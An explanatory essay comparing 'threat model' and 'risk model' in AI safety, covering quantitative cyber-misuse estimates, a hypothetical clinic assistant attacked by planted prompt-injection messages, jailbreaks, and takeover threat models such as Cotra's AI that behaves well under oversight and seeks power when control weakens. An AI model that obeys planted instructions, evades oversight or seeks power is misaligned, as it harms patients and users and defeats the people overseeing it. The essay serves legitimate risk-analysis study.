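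The most serious problem comes from an adversary who learns. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a filter for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up their passwords. An attacker who has failed a hundred times uses those failures to improve the next attempt, so an analyst who treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through.

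In the clinic example, the error can be large. Each attempt has a 50% × 40% × 25% = 5% chance of giving the patient a wrong dose. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the attacker instead learns from each failure, and the chance rises by five percentage points every time, from 5% on the first attempt to 50% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. How fast a real attacker learned would depend largely on what the clinic let them see. If the website displayed the finished draft, they could see within minutes which wording had worked, but if it only confirmed receipt of the request, they would learn very little. An event tree with fixed percentages can't capture that difference because it doesn't represent what the attacker learns.

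### A quantitative model of AI-assisted ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from SaferAI and several partners, applies these methods to nine kinds of cyberattack. The attacks range from an amateur altering an emailed invoice to a powerful state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

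To estimate the chance of success, the team broke each attack into broad steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups, such as gaining access and moving from one machine to another. The team also considered attack trees but decided against them because a tree describes one particular network, data at that level are scarce, and the experts would have had to supply an enormous number of estimates.

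Their most detailed example concerns ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A criminal group breaks in through a web application, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. For a world in which AI gives such groups no real help, the team calculated:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 0.064 is the product of the probabilities of several steps, including a 65% chance of moving through the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files successfully. The damage figure combines a ransom of $165,000 with recovery costs of $650,000. The ransom is an average over all victims, assuming that 30% pay $550,000 each. The team got the $550,000 by taking one survey's average payment of $106,000 and scaling it up by the ratio of mean to median ransom demand in an earlier edition of the survey. Another figure in the same survey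 series suggested that 56% of victims pay, rather than 30%. The team checked their result against what criminals seem to earn and found it plausible, but the $102 million figure alone doesn't show how much it depends on the ratio of mean to median demand.

To add AI to the risk models, the team ranked the hacking tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task but nothing harder, and to estimate each part of the attack when criminals have full use of that system. This is slow because one risk model can require 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Only nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part, and they covered the ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security experts with different backgrounds.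 It also made estimates for the ransomware model so that the team could compare its answers with those of the human experts.

The simulated experts' figures for the ransomware model imply the following yearly damage:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
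| A system that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for the October 2025 systems is about 200 times the bottom. AI increased the expected damage when the team compared averages with averages. The $103 million figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier $102 million, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the earlier figure came from multiplying best guesses together.

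The estimated rise in damage depends on whether human experts or a language model supplied the estimates. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, so the eight risk models that rely only on simulated experts may understate the risk.

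In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage. It decreased expected damage in the other two, which cover ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of that time might hinder very skilled attackers more than help them. But the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowers the average even if nobody believes the danger has fallen, so at least part of the decrease comes from the method.

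Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it, and they expect such models to need constant revision because criminals keep changing their methods. The AI changes too, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a shift, in less than a year, from AI that assists individual attackers to AI agents that carry out multi-stage attacks faster than any human team could. It still proposes using Bayesian networks to help set numerical limits on cyber risk, partly because they can combine evidence about AI systems with evidence about the world.

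### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have combined scenarios with estimates for decades, in a practice called probabilistic risk assessment. To assess a power plant, they identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor's core and calculate the probability of each, often from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

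*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method cannot carry over unchanged. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. The model may also fail in a way that no diagram contains, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This objection is weaker for the clinic. Its fault tree can treat the assistant as one part with a measured error rate and still describe the people around it in detail, as long as the vendor does not update the model after the clinic has measured it.

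In their version, the assessor starts from the AI system's characteristics (what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to) and looks for hazards close to each. This should reveal dangers that a list of familiar worries would leave out. The assessor then traces pathways from those characteristics to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every judgement. A workbook collects the results into a report card.

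The assessor does not have to give exact probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because they consider precise figures unjustified for new or very rare events. The clinic might put the accident in a band from 0.3 to 3 serious harms a year and the attack in a band from 0.03 to 0.3, which would fairly reflect what its managers know. But a safeguard that halved the accidents, from one a year to one every two years, would leave them in the same band, so the report card would show no improvement.

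### The charge of false precision

Sceptics can object that such models present guesses as measurements. A committee that would question the phrase "fairly likely" may accept "6.4%" without question, and after several multiplications it is easy to forget which inputs were guesses. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but also warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving figures too much weight because they look exact. They do not claim that quantitative methods are more accurate than verbal ones.

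Researchers who favor numerical estimates argue mainly that a number can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten and the damage does not rise, the analysts have to find out why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" can be defended after almost any outcome. Published numbers also show experts where they disagree. Two specialists who both call an attack "likely" may discover that one means 30% and the other 80%, and that they disagree about only one step in the scenario.

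This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but current models can do less than it implies. Very few outcomes would contradict a forecast that runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The actual damage is uncertain too, because attackers do not publish their failures and many victims do not disclose their losses. When a model estimates the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen, a year without one is weak evidence for or against the estimate. Murray and colleagues also concede that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, and suggest modelling those separately.

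Analysts can also report uncertainty more fully, using a scale that Touzet and colleagues adopt from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The scale runs from naming a hazard, through worst cases and single best estimates, to a family of curves like Kaplan and Garrick's, each showing the chance of exceeding every level of damage. The curves lie close together when experts largely agree, and the further apart they are, the less any single figure deserves trust. In the five established industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, engineers use probabilities but also require firm guarantees against certain events, whatever their estimated likelihood. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet offer such guarantees for AI models, whose inner workings remain poorly understood.

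A comparison between two risks can be more reliable than the estimate of either one. Both of the clinic's event chains end with the same 25% and 20%, so an error in either figure changes both results by the same proportion, and the accident remains ten times as harmful as the attack. The ratio depends only on the earlier steps, which let through 20 accidental errors a year and two planted ones. Of the earlier figures, the clinic knows least about the number of attempts. One person with a simple program could send 100 messages in an afternoon, and 100 attempts a year would make the attack as harmful as the accident.

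## How AI safety uses the two terms, and the case for each

The clinic's accident and the attack on it fitted into one table, with the same kinds of estimates at each step. AI safety researchers would not all give that table the same name, and they differ even more over what to call the chains of events without the estimates. They rarely argue about the terms. Most define the one they use in a glossary or a footnote, so the differences show only when someone compares the definitions.

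### Four relations between the terms

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model and a risk model. Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving his personal views, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The development model explains how people come to build AGI, which he defines as a powerful AI system, deliberately leaving the level of power vague. The risk model explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, which can happen without an attacker.

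Shah's examples show what each part contributes. In one familiar story, an AI system is a utility maximiser, meaning that it always chooses the plan that scores highest on some fixed measure. Almost any measure gives such a system a reason to gain power and resources and to keep itself running. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building a system that does not maximise, or one that learns the right measure from human behaviour. But the story has no development model, so Shah cannot judge how likely real AGI is to fit the description. Predictions that AGI will come from language models, or from systems that learn by trial and error, lack a risk model. Shah finds both plausible, but he cannot say which remedies would help without an account of what would go wrong.

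In Shah's own threat model, developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, perhaps because of a pandemic. The AI system adapts and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. Shah calls the development model debatable but more likely than not. Particular remedies follow from the risk model, such as having the system fall back on a safe routine in unfamiliar conditions.

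Touzet and colleagues reverse this relation, treating threat modelling as a sub-category of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes an adversary who intends it, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist group. They acknowledge in a footnote that some sources, including NIST, also include threats without an adversary.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats the terms as two names for one process. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies with the most advanced AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter's glossary defines "systemic risk modelling" as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. A systemic risk here is roughly a large-scale danger that comes from the abilities of the most capable models. According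 to the glossary, people often use "threat modelling" and "risk modelling" interchangeably, but the chapter uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

*Threat Model versus Risk Model*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, describes threat modeling and risk modeling as overlapping activities. A threat is a risk factor that involves malicious intent, and building a threat model can count as a type of risk analysis. The terms differ mainly in what "model" means. In "threat model" it means a description of a system's characteristics, like the clinic's data flow diagram, while in "risk model" it often implies a calculation.

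Suppose the clinic's team has written out how the old dose could lead to an overdose but has not estimated anything. Shah and the Commission have much larger harms in mind, but if their definitions are stretched to fit, the four sources classify the team's work in four ways:

| Source | How the terms are related | What the clinic's team has written |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | A threat model contains a risk model | A risk model; a threat model would also explain how developers came to build this kind of assistant |
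| Touzet and colleagues | Threat modelling is risk modelling with an adversary | Half of a risk model, which still needs estimates; not a threat model |
| European Commission | Two names for one process | A risk model |
| Open Risk Manual | One describes a system, the other usually calculates | Probably neither, since the chain contains no malice and no figures |

Other writers define these terms differently. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses "threat model" for a broad category, such as AI that helps cybersecurity experts create weapons previously available only to states. A "risk scenario" is one instance of that category, with details such as the target and timing. In one scenario, an expert uses AI to develop malware as powerful as Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. A blog post, *AI Risk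 Assessment via Threat Modelling*, treats risk assessment as a step in threat modelling, when the team scores the threats it has already found.

### How the loose sense spread

An announcement of Shah's talk, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, gives a simpler version of his definition, in which a threat model is a story of how the world gets from its present state to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Anyone with a good threat model can judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

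Dougherty and Pfau loosen the definition further in *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference entry on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They open by calling a threat model "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out", then give Shah's two-part version as the ideal for AI. The opening definition requires neither an attacker nor a system to defend, and it bears little resemblance to the attack trees and stated assumptions about attackers' abilities used in security engineering.

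In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), researchers at DeepMind applied Shah's division to other people's work because they wanted to generate alignment research projects and choose among them. They warn that their lists of strengths and weaknesses serve that goal and are not overall judgments.

The purpose makes a difference in their treatment of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the danger into six claims:

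1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works.
2. They will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
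5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each claim a probability, starting with 65% for the first, and arrives at a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. This is close to a complete risk model by Touzet and colleagues' definition, since it joins a chain of events to estimates. The DeepMind researchers treat it as an incomplete threat model because Carlsmith does not explain how developers would arrive at such systems. They think that a good estimate for the first claim may require this explanation, and without it they find it hard to come up with concrete research questions. They also suspect that multiplying the probabilities of many claims biases the result downwards, because people rarely assign anything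 close to 100%. For example, someone who cautiously assigns 90% to each of six nearly certain claims ends up with 53%.

An essay by Cotra has both of Shah's parts, a development model and a risk model. In the development model, a company in a hurry takes only obvious precautions and trains a system called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. In the risk model, Alex becomes a capable planner and comes to understand how people train and judge it. It behaves well while they are in control and seeks power when their control weakens. The reviewers praise the clear assumptions but suggest that the training method may be an unnecessary detail, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat.

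They see a related trade-off in a paper by Ngo. Because Ngo describes a specific kind of system, researchers can more easily study the danger in experiments, but the details may become outdated if the technology develops differently. Shah's entry in the review describes training in very general terms, as a long search that makes small random changes to a program and keeps those that improve its score. A development model this general could remain applicable through several generations of AI, but it is harder to study in experiments.

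The loose sense is also common inside AI companies. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls conversations with executives at Google and with other companies in which people want to know what her field is "actually worried about". She also phrases this as a question about "threat models". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the threat models common among major developers: a company's products help someone build biological weapons, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research itself, a threat with no obvious attacker.

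Some researchers mix the two vocabularies in a single document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graders credit a company for "risk modelling" and cite the company's description of its "threat modelling" as evidence. Murray and colleagues list the "threat scenarios" for which they built "risk models". In their usage, a threat scenario becomes a risk model once it has numbers.

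The most widely supported definition of threat modelling covers both attacks and other sources of harm. It comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. The report's glossary defines threat modelling as looking for vulnerabilities in an AI system and trying to foresee how it might be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". "Exploited" and "misused" suggest an attacker, while "otherwise" includes harm from any other source. But the same glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. Read strictly, then, the process starts with those weaknesses but must also anticipate harms that involve no attacker. The glossary has entries for hazard, risk and risk management but none for risk modelling.

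### The case for "risk model"

The clash with security usage is a problem in a document like the European Commission's. The Commission asks companies to analyse how their models could harm society and also to protect those models from theft, for which they have to specify the "threat actors" they are defending against. If the Commission had also called the analysis of harm to society "threat modelling", the word "threat" would have covered both dangers from the model (safety) and dangers to it (security). However, the Commission does not always use "threat" in the narrow sense, since its definition of "insider threats" includes accidental leakage of a model.

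Finance, like security, already uses one of these terms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds no universally accepted definition of risk modelling, and quotes one from finance in which a risk model is "a mathematical representation of a system, commonly incorporating probability distributions". "Risk model" may therefore confuse a banker or an insurer, even if it avoids confusing a security engineer. "Systemic risk" has a similar problem, because Bengio and colleagues use it differently from the AI Act, and warn readers of this in their glossary.

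Chin also makes the most direct argument that "risk model" covers more than "threat model". He thinks the distinction matters because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The catastrophic risks he analyses include environmental damage and gradual loss of human control over AI, neither of which requires anyone to plan an attack.

Chin is right about what the word "threat" suggests, but many people who use it already include accidents. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft staff who test AI products for weaknesses, says the actor in a threat model may be a scammer or a typical chatbot user with no harmful intent. Even so, it defines a weakness as whatever makes "the attack" possible, a term that doesn't fit an ordinary user's question. Chin himself presents his work as a response to the need for "more detailed threat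 models". Definitions alone cannot settle whether the word "threat" leads people to overlook accidents, because that depends on what they do when they analyse a system.

The third argument is that "risk model" matches the language of law and standards. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as ISO/IEC do. A company that signs the Code commits to "systemic risk modelling", so using the regulator's term saves the company from having to translate.

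However, sources use "risk modelling" to describe different work. Under the Code, risk modelling specifies the pathways to harm, and a separate step estimates probability and severity. Touzet and colleagues include those estimates in risk modelling. If a company announces that it has completed its risk modelling, the regulator may expect only pathways, while a reader from SaferAI expects estimates too. Standards also define "risk" differently. Chin adopts the ISO 31000 definition that Touzet and colleagues rejected.

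### The case for "threat model"

The simplest argument for "threat model" is that people already use it. Much of the alignment literature uses the term, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still used it for developers' scenarios a year after the Commission had chosen "risk model". A newcomer who searched only for "risk models" would miss Shah's talk, and the search would not match the DeepMind review's title.

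But "threat model" has more than one established meaning. A security engineer who asks for one may expect to learn what an attacker knows and can do, while an alignment researcher may send her a story about a badly trained AI system. Because both recognise the term, they may take some time to notice the misunderstanding.

The more substantial argument is that a threat model must include a concrete path to harm. People can worry about a risk such as "loss of control" for years without saying how it would happen. Shah's definition requires them to say how developers would build the system and how it would then cause the catastrophe. When he gave the talk, he thought nobody yet had compelling examples of either part.

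This demand comes from Shah's definition, though, not from the words "threat model", and it can be made under either term. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* lets a threat model be a broad category and leaves the details to the risk scenario. Most of the developers' "threat models" in the 2026 list are also closer to headings than to descriptions of a concrete path. But the Commission's "risk modelling" has to specify pathways, and Touzet and colleagues ask for the whole causal chain.

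The main advantage of Shah's version is the development model, because the clinic's team has to know how the vendor built the assistant to know which remedies are available. From the chain of events, the team might propose to stop planted messages by having the assistant take instructions only from the clinic. The vendor cannot promise that this will work, because a language model cannot reliably tell the clinic's instructions from a patient's text. It might work in an older kind of program that reads the dose from a fixed field and ignores everything else.

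Unlike the clinic, which can ask its vendor, AI safety researchers have nobody to ask how the AI systems of ten years from now will work. Shah therefore regards development models as crucial for finding solutions that apply to real systems. Murray and colleagues don't need one, because they estimate how much damage attackers could do with an AI system that solves specified tasks, however its developers built it. Their estimates can show where an attack would become easier, but a researcher who wants to change how a future system learns has to make assumptions about its training. For such research, it would be worth adding a development model to a risk model in SaferAI's sense.

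The last argument for "threat model" is that the term does not lead readers to expect numbers nobody has. The finance definition and the Open Risk Manual's entry both suggest that some readers will expect a risk model to contain a calculation. Chin settled on a third term, "risk pathway modelling", to show that he was mapping routes to harm and not trying to quantify the risk. Readers may learn more from a careful description of an unprecedented catastrophe than from a precise percentage.

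People who use the term "threat model" still have to judge likelihood. Shah judges a research project by whether it makes the story less likely, so someone choosing between two projects has to compare how much each would reduce the chance. What some people call a threat model can also contain a precise figure, such as Carlsmith's 5%. Conversely, the Commission accepts a rating such as "moderate" as an estimate of risk, and Touzet and colleagues allow descriptive categories where numbers are not feasible. A company with little data can therefore acknowledge that whichever term it uses.

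### If everyone switched

If every researcher and company adopted "risk model", most documents would need only a search and replace. The DeepMind researchers would review the same accounts and find the same gaps, and the company that got credit for risk modelling for what it called "threat modelling" would probably get the same grade. But Shah would need a new name for the part of his threat model that he now calls the risk model.

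Security teams would still need the term "threat model" for their assumptions about an attacker, so a company that builds AI would have both threat models and risk models. That could be an improvement if the staff who protect its AI from thieves and the staff who study how it could harm the public currently use one name for different work. The benefit would be smaller in a field such as cyber misuse, where the scenarios already involve attackers and both groups would find most of either document familiar.

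If everyone chose "threat model" instead, companies that had signed the Code would have to explain to regulators that their threat models were the risk modelling it requires. Security engineers would more often have to ask whether a threat model involved an attacker. The clinic would have to call its clerk's lapse a threat, which NIST's broad definition allows, though the usage might seem odd.

Changing the term would matter most when one organisation asks another for an analysis. If the clinic asks its vendor for a threat model, it may receive an attack tree that omits the old dose. If it asks for a risk model, it may receive an error rate for ordinary drafts that leaves out planted messages. Whichever term they use, the managers could avoid both problems by asking for the ways the assistant could injure a patient, by accident or by attack, with the steps in order and an estimate wherever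 the vendor has data. They could also ask how the assistant works and which parts of the analysis would no longer hold if the vendor replaced the language model.

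## The argument that threat modelling favours security risks

Heidy Khlaaf thinks the problem with threat modelling goes beyond unclear wording. She argues that it suits only some of the dangers from AI, and that people who use it for the rest will overlook harm. She made this argument in a March 2023 paper for Trail of Bits, a security company, and posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. It still carries its original date, so its complaints concern work published by early 2023.

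Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Threat modelling is a security method, and security protects a system from its surroundings.
2. With AI, the main concern is harm that the system does to its surroundings.
3. A method built to protect the system will miss much of the harm that the system does.
4. Analysts should therefore start with a safety method and do their threat modelling inside it.

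Khlaaf's own wording is more cautious in places. She recommends safety methods "if safety and harms are the main concerns", and says that they can "often" include threat models. She supports the third premise by explaining what each field is for, but does not describe a team that missed a hazard because it used threat modelling.

She does not want to abandon threat modelling either. She accepts that it can prevent attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as attacks that manipulate a model into causing harm. She also praises earlier work that used a threat model to study privacy in machine learning. She proposes starting with a safety assessment and using threat modelling to identify some of the hazards it covers. The clinic's team would begin by asking how a patient could get the wrong dose, and the planted message would be one of the answers.

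### Starting from the setting

Khlaaf's alternative begins with an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

The assessor picks one of 17 areas of use, such as human health or law, and works through fixed categories, which cover the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise or spread, the characteristics that anti-discrimination rules protect, and the organisation's assets. The assessor must consider every category, even those that seem to carry no risk, and look for hazards that arise from combinations of categories. The assessor then rates each hazard's probability and severity, proposes safeguards, and rates the hazard again, repeating the process until no unacceptable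 risk remains.

At the clinic, the category for people would include the clinician who corrects the drafts. Khlaaf warns that organisations often put a human in the loop without specifying what that person should do, which hides the risks of relying on them. A team that heeded this warning would ask what the clinician can check on a busy morning, and might well find that the screen shows only one of the two doses in the record. The categories for input data and assets would cover the planted message.

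Khlaaf illustrates the method with three hazards. In the first, a program that looks for skin cancer misses it on darker skin because its training images did not represent everyone. In the second, a calculation error affects a self-driving car's speed limit and makes the car accelerate out of control. In the third, workers who label hateful material for training suffer distress from reading it. None of these hazards involves an attacker, so a list of attacks would probably omit all three.

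However, the method needs a defined setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. Khlaaf says that such a model's many possible uses make its risks intractable to assess. She compares the task with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. Her method therefore suits the clinic better than the company that trained the language model, because the company must choose safeguards before it knows who will use the model and for what.

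### Whether threat modelling protects only the system

The first premise fits the best-known security checklists. Each category in STRIDE describes damage to some property of the system, and an accident can leave all those properties intact. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines data integrity as the absence of unauthorised changes. The old dose in the patient's record meets that definition, but it is dangerous because nobody has updated it.

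But NIST's broad definition of a threat, Shostack's four questions and Microsoft's guidance for AI products all allow for accidents. Khlaaf's own definition of security mentions harmful "conditions" as well as hostile agents. Her premise fits the techniques that AI researchers were borrowing at the time better than it fits Microsoft's current advice. Still, a team that works from a checklist of attacks may overlook the clerk's lapse, even if its definition of a threat includes accidents.

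An analyst can also widen the method by listing patients' health, or society as a whole, as an asset to protect. Listing patients' health should help, since it gives the team a reason to think about doses. But naming an asset doesn't identify what could damage it, so a team that turned to STRIDE next would again consider only attacks. "Society" is also too broad to be very useful as a single entry. The skin cancer program might work well for most patients and badly for one group, and an analyst who treats society as one asset may never compare the two. Khlaaf's categories make that comparison harder to skip, because they list 19 characteristics, including race, age and disability.

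Protecting a system sometimes protects other people too. A jailbreak tricks a model into giving help its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research point out that bomb-building instructions from a jailbroken model are usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is an important part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. As models become more powerful, the same failure will become more dangerous, and developers will need reliable guardrails. This is a good reason to study guardrails in their own right. But a security researcher who does so can spend years on a guardrail without asking who would be hurt if it failed, which is close to what Khlaaf fears.

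### Harm to others, with and without an adversary

Most people in AI safety would agree that harm to the outside world is the main concern. Khlaaf adds that a system can do such harm while working as its designers intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to speed up, brake or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement could cause a crash without any fault or attack.

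But we can infer little about a harm's cause from who or what it affects. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the attack harms the public, so it is a safety problem under Khlaaf's rule. Yet the cause is an adversary who adapts, and security engineers developed threat modelling to deal with adversaries. To establish her third premise, Khlaaf would need to show that most of the harm AI does to others involves no adversary, and she does not try to.

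Qi and colleagues use misuse as their main example of a problem that needs both fields. Safety researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests, which works well against someone who asks plainly and gives up after a refusal. But a determined adversary will reword the request until the model complies, so the developer also has to defend the model's refusals against attack, and most of the remaining work is security.

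*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a later paper that builds on their work, also places misuse where the two fields overlap. But it uses the word "misuse" for more than deliberate harm. One of its examples is a user who relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, which most people would call an accident. If "misuse" includes cases like this, listing misuse among the leading concerns does not show that adversaries are a leading concern.

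Whether accidents or attacks cause more harm depends on the system. In the clinic's table, which uses invented figures, accidents caused ten times as much harm as attacks, which supports Khlaaf's order of work. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, attacks could easily cause more harm, and it would then be a mistake for an assessor to start with accidents.

### What defending against an attacker leaves out

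A defender of threat modelling might reply that a system strong enough to resist an attacker will also withstand accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* contains an example that partly supports this. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows noise has corrupted the message. The checksum does not stop Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice uses a message authentication code, which also depends on a key that only she and Bob know.

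The authentication code detects noise as well as tampering, so the defence against an attacker also covers the accident. But it verifies only that the message arrived as Alice sent it. If Alice is the clinic and Bob the pharmacist, and Alice has copied the old dose, the message will pass the check even though the dose is wrong. Security measures can cover accidents that resemble an attack, such as corrupted data, but they do not help with a mistake that an authorised person made before the message was sent.

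A security mindset can also lead people to reject useful safeguards. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers tend to judge a defence as a simple pass or fail, so one successful attack can largely discredit it. Someone with this habit may neglect a cheap measure that prevents many accidents because a determined attacker could bypass it. For example, a strict security reviewer might dismiss the clinic's check against the last dose a doctor set because a bribed employee could defeat it by editing the record, even though the check would still catch most of the old doses.

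This supports the third premise better than Khlaaf's general account of what the two fields are for, because it describes how the loss would occur. But it applies only to teams that judge every safeguard by whether an attacker could defeat it.

### Red teaming and false assurance

Khlaaf also objects to the way AI researchers borrow terms, such as "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful answers, after which the developer updates the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would describe this better, because the testers are looking for unusual inputs that make the model fail.

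Khlaaf says that borrowed terms can mislead people about what a system has achieved and give them a false sense of safety. If the vendor tells the clinic that a red team has tested the assistant, the managers may conclude that it can withstand a skilled attacker, even if the testers only spent a week asking it rude questions. She gives no example of a buyer who was misled, but the risk is easy to believe, since anyone who knows the term's original meaning could be misled.

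Qi and colleagues also find that early red teaming of language models seldom included the attacks that security researchers routinely consider. Like Khlaaf, they cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues and consider it a weak security test. Khlaaf wants a more accurate name for such tests, while Qi and colleagues want testers to state which attackers they have in mind and, if those attackers are determined, to act more like them.

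This agreement counts against the view that security terms pull attention towards security, because the researchers took a term from security and then did work that Khlaaf herself classifies as safety. In this case, the term's meaning seems to have changed to fit the work. Her warning about false assurance still stands, since an outsider may expect the old meaning.

### The opposite charge

Qi and colleagues worry at least as much about the reverse mistake, in which people concerned with safety underestimate attackers. Safety engineers often use past data to estimate how likely a failure is, but such data are a poor guide to what an attacker who adapts will do. A failure that would happen by accident one time in a million may happen every time if an attacker controls its trigger.

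The difference also appears in how researchers train models. Suppose L measures how bad a model's output is and θ stands for the model's adjustable settings. The two approaches are then:

- **Safety:** choose θ to minimise the *average* of L(θ, x) over the inputs x that the developer expects.
- **Security:** choose θ to minimise the *maximum* of L(θ, a) over the inputs a that an attacker could send.

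The first approach depends on having a representative collection of inputs. Qi and colleagues say developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests this way, using a large collection of prohibited questions. An attacker can look for a question outside the collection.

Improving the worst case can make the average worse. Training a model on inputs designed to fool it, known as adversarial training, makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the clinic's vendor offers two versions of the assistant. The standard version gets the dose wrong in 0.1% of ordinary drafts and obeys every planted instruction. The hardened version gets the dose wrong in 0.3% of ordinary drafts but obeys only 20% of planted instructions. With 100,000 ordinary drafts and ten attacks a year, the standard version produces 110 wrong drafts and the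 hardened version 302.

An analyst who considered only the worst case would choose the hardened version, while one who considered only ordinary drafts would choose the standard version, regardless of the number of attacks. The two versions produce equal numbers of wrong drafts at 250 attacks a year. But if the clinician misses 10% of ordinary errors and 40% of planted ones, as in the earlier table, the hardened version lets fewer wrong doses past the clinician once there are more than about 63 attacks a year. The clinic needs both analyses to find these break-even points, and its choice depends on the number of attacks, which is the figure it knows least about.

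Khlaaf partly answers the charge, because she too rejects methods based on random failure. Engineers can measure how often an electrical component breaks down, but software fails when particular conditions expose a design flaw, and it will fail again whenever those conditions return. She therefore prefers methods that examine the whole system, such as MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard. But her scheme still multiplies severity by probability, and she leaves estimating the probability to later research. Estimating the probability of an attack requires predicting what an adversary will do after the clinic has installed its safeguards, and her categories do not include a method for doing that.

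Medical devices are a case where a safety process left security out. Qi and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on this in 2022. This is evidence against the idea that a safety framework will naturally cover security threats. The cause may have been the age of the rules more than the word "safety", if the rules were written for devices that nobody could reach over a network. Either way, manufacturers began to cover security consistently only after officials explicitly required it.

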